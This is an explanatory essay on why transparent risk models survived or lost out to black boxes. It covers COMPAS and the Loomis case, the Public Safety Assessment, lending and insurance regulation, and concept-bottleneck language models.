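US courts and prisons buy risk scores from software companies. The best known is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed it to help corrections departments supervise offenders and plan their treatment, and judges later began to consult it on bail and sentences. Simple models with published formulas predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does. One published score is used much more widely than COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, but COMPAS has kept other parts of the market.

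### What COMPAS calculates

Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items from the person's criminal file and an interview. The items include arrests, earlier probation, drug use, whether the person's mother was ever arrested, and how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. According to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), the software turns the answers into 43 scales. Some are risk scales, which run from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or above usually counts as high. The rest are need scales, which identify problems that a treatment programme might address.

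Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

Each of the last three inputs is a subscale that combines several answers. The guide does not give the weights. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning method, and it is a black box only because its details are secret. With the weights and the rules for the subscales, a defence lawyer could recalculate a client's score on paper.

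In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula from the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide's formula were exact, those lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. Each extra year of age lowered the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

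Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that it was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily make the same mistake. They also report that Northpointe described COMPAS as a logistic regression and was trying to make the model public under a patent. In January 2026, Severson still described the weights as proprietary.

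### Errors on the form

Rudin worries that a long questionnaire gives staff many chances to enter something wrong. If they make a mistake on 1 per cent of items, independently of each other, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of items. For 130 items, this is 73 per cent.

Most of those mistakes would not affect a risk score. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that the great majority of the 137 items measure needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and her colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the items. The two counts are compatible because one input can combine several answers. With 26 items, 23 per cent of forms would contain a relevant mistake, and only some of those mistakes would change a person's risk level.

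When a mistake does matter, secrecy makes it hard to correct. Glenn Rodríguez noticed a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after a parole board turned him down. He could show that the answer was wrong but not that it had changed his score, because he could not rerun the calculation.

Simple published scores can also be wrong. In California, someone calculating a short, transparent score entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly, so the history looked less serious than it was. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial. A readable formula lets people trace such an error, but someone still has to check the entries in time.

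### A three-rule alternative

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether any transparent model could match COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced this rule list from the Broward County data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
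3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. Checking every list would take far too long. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 970,000 ways to choose and order three of them, and 94 million ways to choose and order four.

The program therefore builds lists one rule at a time and abandons those that start badly. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistake. This makes the sum of the errors and rule penalties so far a minimum for every longer list that begins the same way. Suppose λ, the penalty per rule, is 0.01, and the best list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 per cent of people, for a total of 0.36. If another list has already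 misclassified 35 per cent of people after two rules, its total can't be lower than 0.37, so the program drops it and every possible continuation.

CORELS also rejects rules that apply to too few people to justify the penalty for adding a rule. When two unfinished lists use the same conditions in a different order, and so cover the same people, it continues only with the more accurate one. Once it has checked or excluded every list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute on the Broward data. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from the same conditions, so another kind of model might still do better.

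In tests on people left out of the training data, the rule list was right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Random forests were no more accurate than the rule list. None of these results is impressive. About 45 per cent of the people in the dataset were arrested again within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

The comparison slightly favours the rule list because it was trained on data about other Broward residents, while Northpointe developed COMPAS for use across the country. A yes-or-no prediction also gives a judge less information than a score from 1 to 10. Rudin and her colleagues do not recommend using the list in court. They value it because people can see what is wrong with it, for example that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no earlier offences.

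### Lay people and two-variable models

Other researchers have also matched COMPAS with very little information. In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people with no legal training seven facts about each of a set of Broward defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. According to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Software Biased and No Better Human Behavior Prediction*, the participants were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Dressel and Farid also found that a model using only age and number of earlier convictions performed about as well as COMPAS.

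In its response, equivant said that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-variable model on the same sample, which would exaggerate its accuracy. Overfitting is a reasonable concern with complex models, but a model with two inputs is unlikely to overfit thousands of cases. The company also argued that the result supported COMPAS by confirming that the score reaches an AUC of 0.70, an increasingly accepted standard for such tools. This defends COMPAS as a competent score but does not justify paying for it or keeping its formula secret.

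Zeng, Ustun and Rudin tested the idea on a larger scale in 2017, using records of about 34,000 prisoners released in 15 states. They used a program to build scorecards with small whole-number points that predicted several types of reoffending, including drug and violent crimes. Rudin reports that interpretable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate for each definition of reoffending.

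Some of this evidence predates the public controversy over COMPAS. A concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites a 2014 study in which a model using sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did just as well as COMPAS.

### The ProPublica dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that COMPAS made different mistakes about black and white defendants in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white ones as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white ones as low risk.

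Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows that both sides could be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, arrested again | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, arrested again | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Not arrested again, but rated high risk | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
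| Arrested again, but rated low risk | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

A given rating corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high rating. When two groups have different rearrest rates, no score can meet both standards of fairness unless it predicts perfectly.

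ProPublica also fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected them even after allowing for age and criminal history. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder, called the article's statistics faulty. Rudin and her colleagues pointed out that the regression assumed age had a straight-line effect on the score, so it may have attributed part of the effect of age to race. For each model of the scores that they built with race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. But they couldn't prove that COMPAS ignores race either, because they lacked the answers to many of the questions it uses.

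Publishing the formula would have shown how COMPAS uses its inputs, but it would not have settled which standard of fairness should apply. Rudin and her colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, because black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its bar charts. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

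Loomis argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It distinguished his case from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that the defendant never saw, because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong.

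Under this reasoning, access to the inputs is an adequate substitute for access to the formula. The Rodríguez case shows why it may not be, since a prisoner can find a wrong answer and still be unable to show that it mattered. Rudin and her colleagues also quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who says that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, set the terms of supervision, or assess whether someone can live safely in the community, though it may not be the deciding factor. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report to a judge that includes COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that:

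- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
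- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warnings advise caution but do not explain how far a judge should adjust a score. COMPAS does not use the current charge, for instance, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. One Broward defendant with no earlier offences was charged with kidnapping and received the lowest possible score.

The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about its product, but the court refused the offer over her dissent. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

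### The Public Safety Assessment

Judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to decide whether to release people before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation now part of Arnold Ventures, paid for its development and lets courts use it free. Researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). Staff need only nine facts, all from administrative records, so they don't have to interview anyone. If each item were wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 9 per cent of forms would contain a mistake.

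The PSA gives separate scores for missing a court hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes all the points. These are the ones for a new arrest:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
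| Earlier violent convictions | one or two 1; three or more 2 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | one 1; two or more 2 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A second table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old who has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one hearing last year and, according to the records, has another charge pending. The total is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7, which gives a score of 5. The defence lawyer can challenge this score in a way that Rodríguez could not challenge COMPAS. If the lawyer can show that prosecutors had dropped the other charge before the arrest, the total falls to 4 and the score to 3.

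Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction has to draw up its own table matching PSA scores to release conditions. Judges can depart from the table. Two defendants with a score of 5 may therefore face different conditions in different counties.

The PSA is far more widely used than COMPAS for decisions before trial. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, based on research from around 2019, found the PSA in five states and 59 other counties, with a combined population of 56 million. It found COMPAS in use before trial in 11 counties with 4.3 million people. By 2020, La Crosse County, where a judge had sentenced Loomis, was using the PSA. *A new scientific method for bail reform* (Negussie and Gaddy, February 2023) reported more than 50 jurisdictions using the PSA, probably counted differently. Researchers have since tested it across New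 Mexico in *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

The Public Safety Assessment was not only readable but also free, it needed no interview, and a foundation paid for guidance on using it. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, a study of seven counties, found that places with existing pretrial services were generally more likely to adopt it and had less trouble doing so. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, from the national association of pretrial agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated tools.

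### PATTERN and the disclosure laws

The federal government also chose a published score. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and the Justice Department released one called PATTERN in 2019. It adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and behaviour in prison, with separate scales for men and women. Prisoners generally need a minimum or low risk rating to use the credits they earn through prison programmes towards earlier release.

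Publishing the points did not prevent mistakes. A Justice Department review in 2021 found errors in how an earlier version of the tool had been developed and scored. It also found that some of the scales overpredicted reoffending among black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white ones.

In 2019, Idaho went further than the Wisconsin court by passing a law against secrecy in pretrial risk scores. The law lets the public inspect the data and records used to build and validate a tool, and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. Developers cannot use trade secrecy to withhold this material in a criminal case. The law does not ban complex models, so a developer could comply by publishing a model made of a thousand decision trees. But it would remove secrecy, the main obstacle to reading a formula like the one in COMPAS.

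In the same year, California took another approach with Senate Bill 36, which introduced validation and reporting requirements for pretrial agencies that use risk scores, according to the County of Los Angeles' *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2021). These requirements help the public learn how well a score performs, which a published formula alone does not show.

### Disputes that publication did not settle

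In 2018 more than 100 organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, signed a statement of concern about risk assessment, according to *The Biased Algorithm* (2019). Many critics object to the data, whichever model uses them. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, a score that predicts arrests will reproduce that difference, even if everyone can see how the score is calculated. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had long promoted such scores, withdrew its support for similar reasons.

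The bail industry also attacked the PSA. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020) quotes the head of the American Bail Coalition, who said nobody had bothered to test these systems for racial bias when building them. The coalition represents businesses that lose customers when courts release people without bail. The PSA's promoters replied that it was objective and pointed to their validation studies.

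Rudin and her colleagues think abandoning the scores would make matters worse, because judges would go back to deciding by intuition, which nobody can inspect or adjust. Their argument depends on judges following the scores, and the evidence on that is mixed. The PSA's promoters say it can increase release rates without more crime or missed hearings. But the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider an earlier risk score, and found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave the court PSA reports in randomly chosen cases and found that the reports had little overall effect on its decisions.

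### Why agencies still buy COMPAS

The PSA replaces only part of what COMPAS does. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses both. The PSA informs decisions about release, while the county jail uses COMPAS to decide where to house the people it holds. The PSA's score for missed court hearings would help little with housing decisions, as would the three rules from CORELS. Jail policy requires an objective classification tool, and trained staff complete the COMPAS assessment within 72 hours of admission. They then assign each person to one of nine custody levels, overriding the COMPAS result in about 5 per cent of cases.

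Corrections departments also want the need scales, which help them identify who might benefit from drug treatment or job training. Rudin and her colleagues doubt that all the questions are necessary for this, but they have only tested alternatives to the risk scores. A department that switched to a free risk score would still have to assess needs another way.

COMPAS is also part of a wider software package, the Northpointe Suite. An agency that dropped it would have to change its forms, retrain staff, transfer old records and validate the replacement. This work probably matters more to a large department than the licence fee, though there is little published evidence on how agencies decide. The buyer is often not the person who relies on the score. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and judges then received the scores in reports the department prepared.

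Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, the model is interpretable to its buyers but not to defendants, as with lenders' scorecards. An agency that can already see the formula has little reason to pay to have it published. Idaho's law gives defendants a right to the calculation behind a pretrial score, but it does not cover a jail that uses COMPAS to assign cells.

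## What separates the cases where transparent models held on from those where they lost

Readable models lasted in some markets and lost in others, sometimes within the same profession. The table compares seven uses. The accuracy gap is how much more accurate the best black box is than a good readable model.

| Use | Buyer | Who bears an error | Must an outsider inspect the model? | Accuracy gap | Who earns from it | What prevailed |
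|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | lenders | lender, applicant | supervisors check the bank's controls | usually small | FICO, newer vendors | scorecards, with complex models gaining |
| Car and home insurance prices | insurers | insurer, customer | yes, and many states can refuse it | no good public figure | insurers, software firms | readable formulas |
| Bedside scores | none (free) | patient | no | about 0.02 AUC or less | nobody directly | readable scores |
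| Sepsis alerts | hospitals | patient | not for Epic's first version | unknown | Epic | unpublished regression, then boosted trees |
| Image readers | hospitals | patient | the FDA reviews safety and performance | large | vendors | neural networks |
| Release before trial | none (free) | defendant, public | rarely | about none | nobody directly | a published score |
| Jails and prisons | corrections departments | prisoner, public | rarely | about none for risk scores | equivant | a secret formula |

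Seven cases can't prove what causes adoption, but they can count against an explanation that predicts the wrong winner.

### Accuracy, secrecy and the cost of building

Neural networks succeeded at reading scans because no interpretable model has matched their accuracy. Accuracy does not explain the success of COMPAS, because a model with three rules was as accurate on the Broward County data.

Interpretable models can perform almost as well as much newer models on some tabular problems. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the best boosted trees and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model for tables. The interpretable model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

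The size of a gap also depends on how people measure it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both problems, the best black box was less than one percentage point more accurate overall than the best readable model. But the team assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the county would care most about the quarter that the model ranked highest. In that quarter, 85 per cent of the boosted trees' picks were correct, compared with 78 per cent for the best readable model. With 5,400 of 21,600 houses inspected, that is about 380 more correct picks. For the pupils, logistic regression and boosted trees tied on the same measure.

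The idea that firms choose black boxes because secrecy protects their income fits COMPAS, whose owner still keeps the weights secret. It doesn't fit insurance, where Akur8 sells software that produces formulas its customers can file with regulators. In lending, a firm can profit from secrecy without using a complex model. Zhong and colleagues describe sparse additive models, a family that includes scorecards, as the most common kind in financial risk scoring, and a lender can keep one as secret as any neural network. Protecting income is therefore a better explanation for why a firm hides its formula than for why it chooses a complex one.

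The cost of building a readable model can explain why a small credit union that cannot afford an analyst buys a complex model from a vendor. It does not explain why agencies pay for COMPAS risk scores, because the three rules that matched those scores took under a minute to find. However, those rules would not replace COMPAS's need scales.

Buying software does not always remove the cost of building an interpretable model. Rudin notes that in 2017 the decision trees from one vendor, Interpretable AI, often did no better than a method from 1984. She also argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. That may well be true for society as a whole, but the organisation that pays the analysts is not always the one harmed by the flaw.

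### Harm, legal duties and demand

The explanation that buyers choose black boxes because they do not bear the harm fits jails and prisons, but not the courts that adopted the Public Safety Assessment. A prisoner may serve extra time because of a wrong score, while the department that bought the model and the company that sold it lose little. Rudin compares the sellers' position to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The courts do not bear the harm of a wrongful detention either, yet they chose a published score.

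Even buyers who bear the losses from a model's errors don't always prefer readable models. An insurer that sets a price too low loses its own money, so it has a reason to read the formula. A lender also loses its own money when a borrower defaults, but this can push it towards boosted trees if they predict defaults better. Bearing the loss favours readable models only where reading the model is a good way to find the expensive errors.

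One possible reason transparent models lost is that the law accepts after-the-fact explanations. This fits lending, where the legal duty to give reasons for a refusal no longer gave scorecards much of an advantage once SHAP could supply those reasons. It doesn't fit sepsis alerts, because hospitals had no comparable duty to explain each alert. It doesn't fit insurance either, because most insurers still file GLMs even though reviewers accept SHAP plots, though reviewers can also ask for the whole model.

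Weak user demand for transparency fits the case of Epic's sepsis model. According to Epic, hospital administrators could see the formula, but few seem to have noticed its problems. Weak demand does not fit the case of bedside scores, which doctors adopted without any legal requirement. Rudin and colleagues cite a survey by Umang Bhatt and others, which found that organisations often use explanations only to find faults in their models and do not show them to users.

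Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, assume that demand for explanations is stronger. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and explains nothing, and a doctor who is wrong 15 per cent of the time but can explain every decision. They write that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. They offer this illustration without data, and hospitals' purchases of image-reading tools suggest that many buyers overcome the hesitation.

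### What people do with a model they can read

Demand may be weak partly because seeing inside a model helps its users less than researchers expect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The researchers varied whether the formula had two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. For nearly all the apartments, everyone got the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

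The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see it were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small home. People who could see the weights could have worked this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see them.

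| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to typical US levels | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimate before seeing the model | no |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | no guessing of the model's prediction | yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | a message pointed out the odd number of rooms | no |

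Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the strange layout. Their fourth experiment supports this, since a short warning removed the difference. They suggest that software should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and show the weights only on request.

The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee and had no money at stake, so a loan officer or a doctor might behave differently. The experiments also did not test which kind of model people would adopt. But the researchers designed the trap by reading their own formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading the model helped the people who studied it in advance for weaknesses, but not those who used it to price one apartment after another.

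Bell and colleagues showed the pupil models to 168 people who worked in education and the house models to 168 who worked in property. Each person used one readable model (a linear regression or a decision tree) and one black box (a random forest with or without SHAP), in random order. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name the input that most affected its output overall.

On average, people did about equally well with readable models and black boxes on both tasks, and they found the readable models more confusing. In the education group, people were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP. People were worst at naming the most important input when they used decision trees. Many chose the question at the top of the tree, although the instructions stated that another input mattered more.

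These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they appear. Every participant, including those with a black box, received a summary of how important each input was, which gave them much of the answer to the second task. Bell and colleagues also admit that that task's wording confused some people. Participants didn't have to find a fault in either task, and a person can learn to predict a model's output in ordinary cases without noticing that it would send an asthma patient home.

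### When a regulator should insist on a simple model

A regulator can study a model for longer than a loan officer can, but may still be unable to follow all of it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, two of whom later ran the FinRegLab tests, describe this situation in an economic model. A regulator oversees a lender whose aims differ from its own, and it can take in only a short summary of the lender's model. It can respond in two ways:

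- It can restrict the lender to models simple enough for the regulator to understand and control completely.
- It can allow any model but audit it. The regulator fits a simple formula to the model's predictions, using a few chosen inputs, and requires that formula to match a target.

Under an audit, the lender obeys the regulator on the part of the model that the summary covers and does as it likes with the rest. The audit gives the regulator a better result if

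smallest average of (f − g − s)² < smallest average of (g − t)².

Here f is the prediction the lender would prefer for an applicant and g is the one the regulator would prefer. The formula s can use only the audited inputs, and t can use only the inputs allowed in a simple model. The left side is the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is what the regulator loses by insisting on a simple model.

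In this invented example, applicants differ in whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home, and all four combinations are equally common. The lender treats a credit line as a good sign because people who have one default less often in normal times. The regulator cares about recessions, when they default more often. The figures are predicted default risks in per cent.

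| Applicant | Lender's choice | Regulator's ideal | Simple model (past default only) | Audit of past default | Audit of credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| No default, credit line | 6 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Past default, no credit line | 30 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| Past default, credit line | 26 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 34 |
| Average squared distance from ideal | 32 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

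If the regulator audits past default, it finds that the lender's average for people who have never defaulted is 8 per cent and requires 12. The lender adds 4 points to everyone in that group but still rates those with a credit line as safer. The simple model does better because it doesn't use the credit line. But if the regulator audits the credit line, the disagreement disappears, and the lender can keep using past default, on which both sides agree.

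Blattner and colleagues call this kind of audit targeted. The input that most affects a prediction is not necessarily the one the regulator should worry about. A general-purpose explanation tool would probably have highlighted past default, because past default changes the lender's prediction by 20 points and the credit line changes it by only 4.

Even the badly chosen audit would be better than the simple model if the lender and the regulator disagreed less. Suppose the lender lowers the risk by 4 points for a credit line and the regulator would lower it by 3. Auditing past default would then leave an average squared distance of 0.25, compared with 2.25 for the simple model.

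A simple model is the better choice when no short summary can capture the disagreement. Suppose the regulator wants a predicted risk of 12 per cent for everyone without a past default and 32 per cent for everyone with one, which a simple model based on past default would give exactly. The lender's four predictions, in the order of the table, are 16, 8, 28 and 36. Their averages match the regulator's for people with and without a past default, and also for people with and without a credit line, so the lender would pass an audit of either input even though every prediction is wrong by 4 points.

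The regulator has no reason to restrict the model if both sides agree on every applicant's risk and differ only in which applicants matter most to them. With enough data, a complex model can be accurate for every applicant, whereas a simple one has to be less accurate for some.

Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on the credit files of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender used boosted trees with 518 inputs and approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. Each audit covered five inputs.

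| Policy | Lead of non-minority applicants in approval rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |
| Audit of inputs that best predict repayment | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Audit of inputs that best predict minority status | almost none | 0.1031 |

Both audits beat the simple model on both measures, but that model was a linear regression with five inputs, much cruder than a good scorecard. It also did not divide inputs into ranges, which had helped logistic regression in the FICO contest. The lending test is therefore evidence against very short models, but it does not show how an audit would compare with the best readable model.

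A targeted audit also requires a regulator that knows what to look for and can enforce the result. The pneumonia researchers gave up their neural network because they feared faults nobody had thought of. An audit aimed at a known concern, such as the treatment of older patients, could have missed the asthma problem.

### Conditions that recur where readable models lasted

Four conditions recur in the cases where readable models lasted, though no case clearly had all of them:

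- A named person or body has to inspect the model and has the power to refuse it.
- The data are tabular.
- The accuracy gap is small.
- Somebody other than the licence buyer pays for the model.

All the cases where transparent models lasted involved tabular data, and the accuracy gap was small wherever anyone measured it. But both conditions also held for COMPAS, so they make a readable model possible without ensuring that anyone will use it. A small gap also matters only if buyers know about it, and nobody has published a fair comparison for sepsis alerts, for example. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. This is weaker than the ban she proposed, but it would show buyers how large the gap is.

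Insurance is the clearest case in which someone inspects the model. The Nevada Division of Insurance explains in *A Regulatory Vantage Point* that it must see a model before it can approve it, and that insurers need approval for all personal insurance rates before using them. A bank, by contrast, doesn't need a supervisor's approval before using a complex model.

The prospect of such a review can affect a model before anyone files it. In *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge*, an actuary named Andrews recalls that her former employer's legal department had to approve every variable in her models. She suspects that other insurers are less careful. Jim Weiss, who often answers regulators' questions for the insurance data company ISO, advises choosing variables with great care.

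Bedside scores and the Public Safety Assessment lasted without an official inspector of this kind. Guideline committees influenced which medical scores doctors used but could not forbid the others. In both fields, the developers did not depend on licence fees. Public grants supported much of the pneumonia research, and a foundation paid for the pretrial score. Rudin has suggested extending this approach by paying developers a lump sum to build models and release them to the public. She expects this to appeal mainly to academics and charities. Somebody would also have to pay for later validation and staff training, which a vendor can cover from its yearly fees.

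Insurers pay for their own models and still mostly use readable ones, so an inspector who can refuse a model seems able to make up for the lack of an outside payer. Corrections departments that buy COMPAS have neither an outside payer nor such an inspector. Most lenders also lack both, and their scorecards now compete with boosted trees and constrained neural networks.

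## Language models designed to be interpretable

Interpretable models have tended to last where the data is tabular and they perform nearly as well as black boxes. Language modeling meets neither condition, since it works on text and no interpretable model comes close to the best language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It passes these numbers through many layers, which multiply them by stored weights and combine them with information from earlier tokens. The intermediate results are called activations. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone can download the weights of an openly published model, but its calculation is still opaque because it involves billions of them. Most frontier language models are also opaque because their developers keep the weights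 secret.

Language models are hard to interpret partly because of their size, but also because a single neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, may respond to inputs that seem unrelated. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if the network represents them as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three then change the first neuron, and the last two change it by the same amount, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which of those two is present.

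### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that represents a model's input as named concepts before the model makes a prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added such a layer to existing language models. Their method for classifying texts, for example as positive or negative restaurant reviews, has five steps.

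1. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. They used 248 concepts for reviews from the website Yelp.
2. A separate program scored how similar each training text was to each concept.
3. They set a score to zero if it was negative or if the concept belonged to a different class from the text.
4. They trained one neuron per concept to match these scores.
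5. They trained a final layer that multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

The final layer adds up the neurons' contributions to a score. One of the team's examples is a review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "overpriced" contributes −2.0, "amazing flavors" +1.2 and "generous portion sizes" +0.4. The total is −0.4, so the model classifies the review as negative. Someone who thinks price should not count can switch off the "overpriced" neuron, which raises the total to +1.6.

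When the team switched off "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A second language model found a clear complaint about price in 2,162 of them, or 79 per cent. The neuron had apparently responded to something else in the other 564. Step 3 may partly explain this. A positive review that mentions high prices gets a zero for "overpriced", so the neuron learns a mixture of high prices and general dissatisfaction. The label on such a neuron is less reliable than the label on a scorecard's row for missed payments.

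The classifiers, built on small language models, were nearly as accurate as ordinary versions. On four datasets they came within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary version, and on two they did slightly better. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a writer might need. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck may discard information that its concepts do not capture. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed neurons alongside those named for concepts. The final layer might then have relied only on the unnamed neurons, so the team trained a classifier to detect the concepts from those neurons, and trained the neurons to make the classifier fail.

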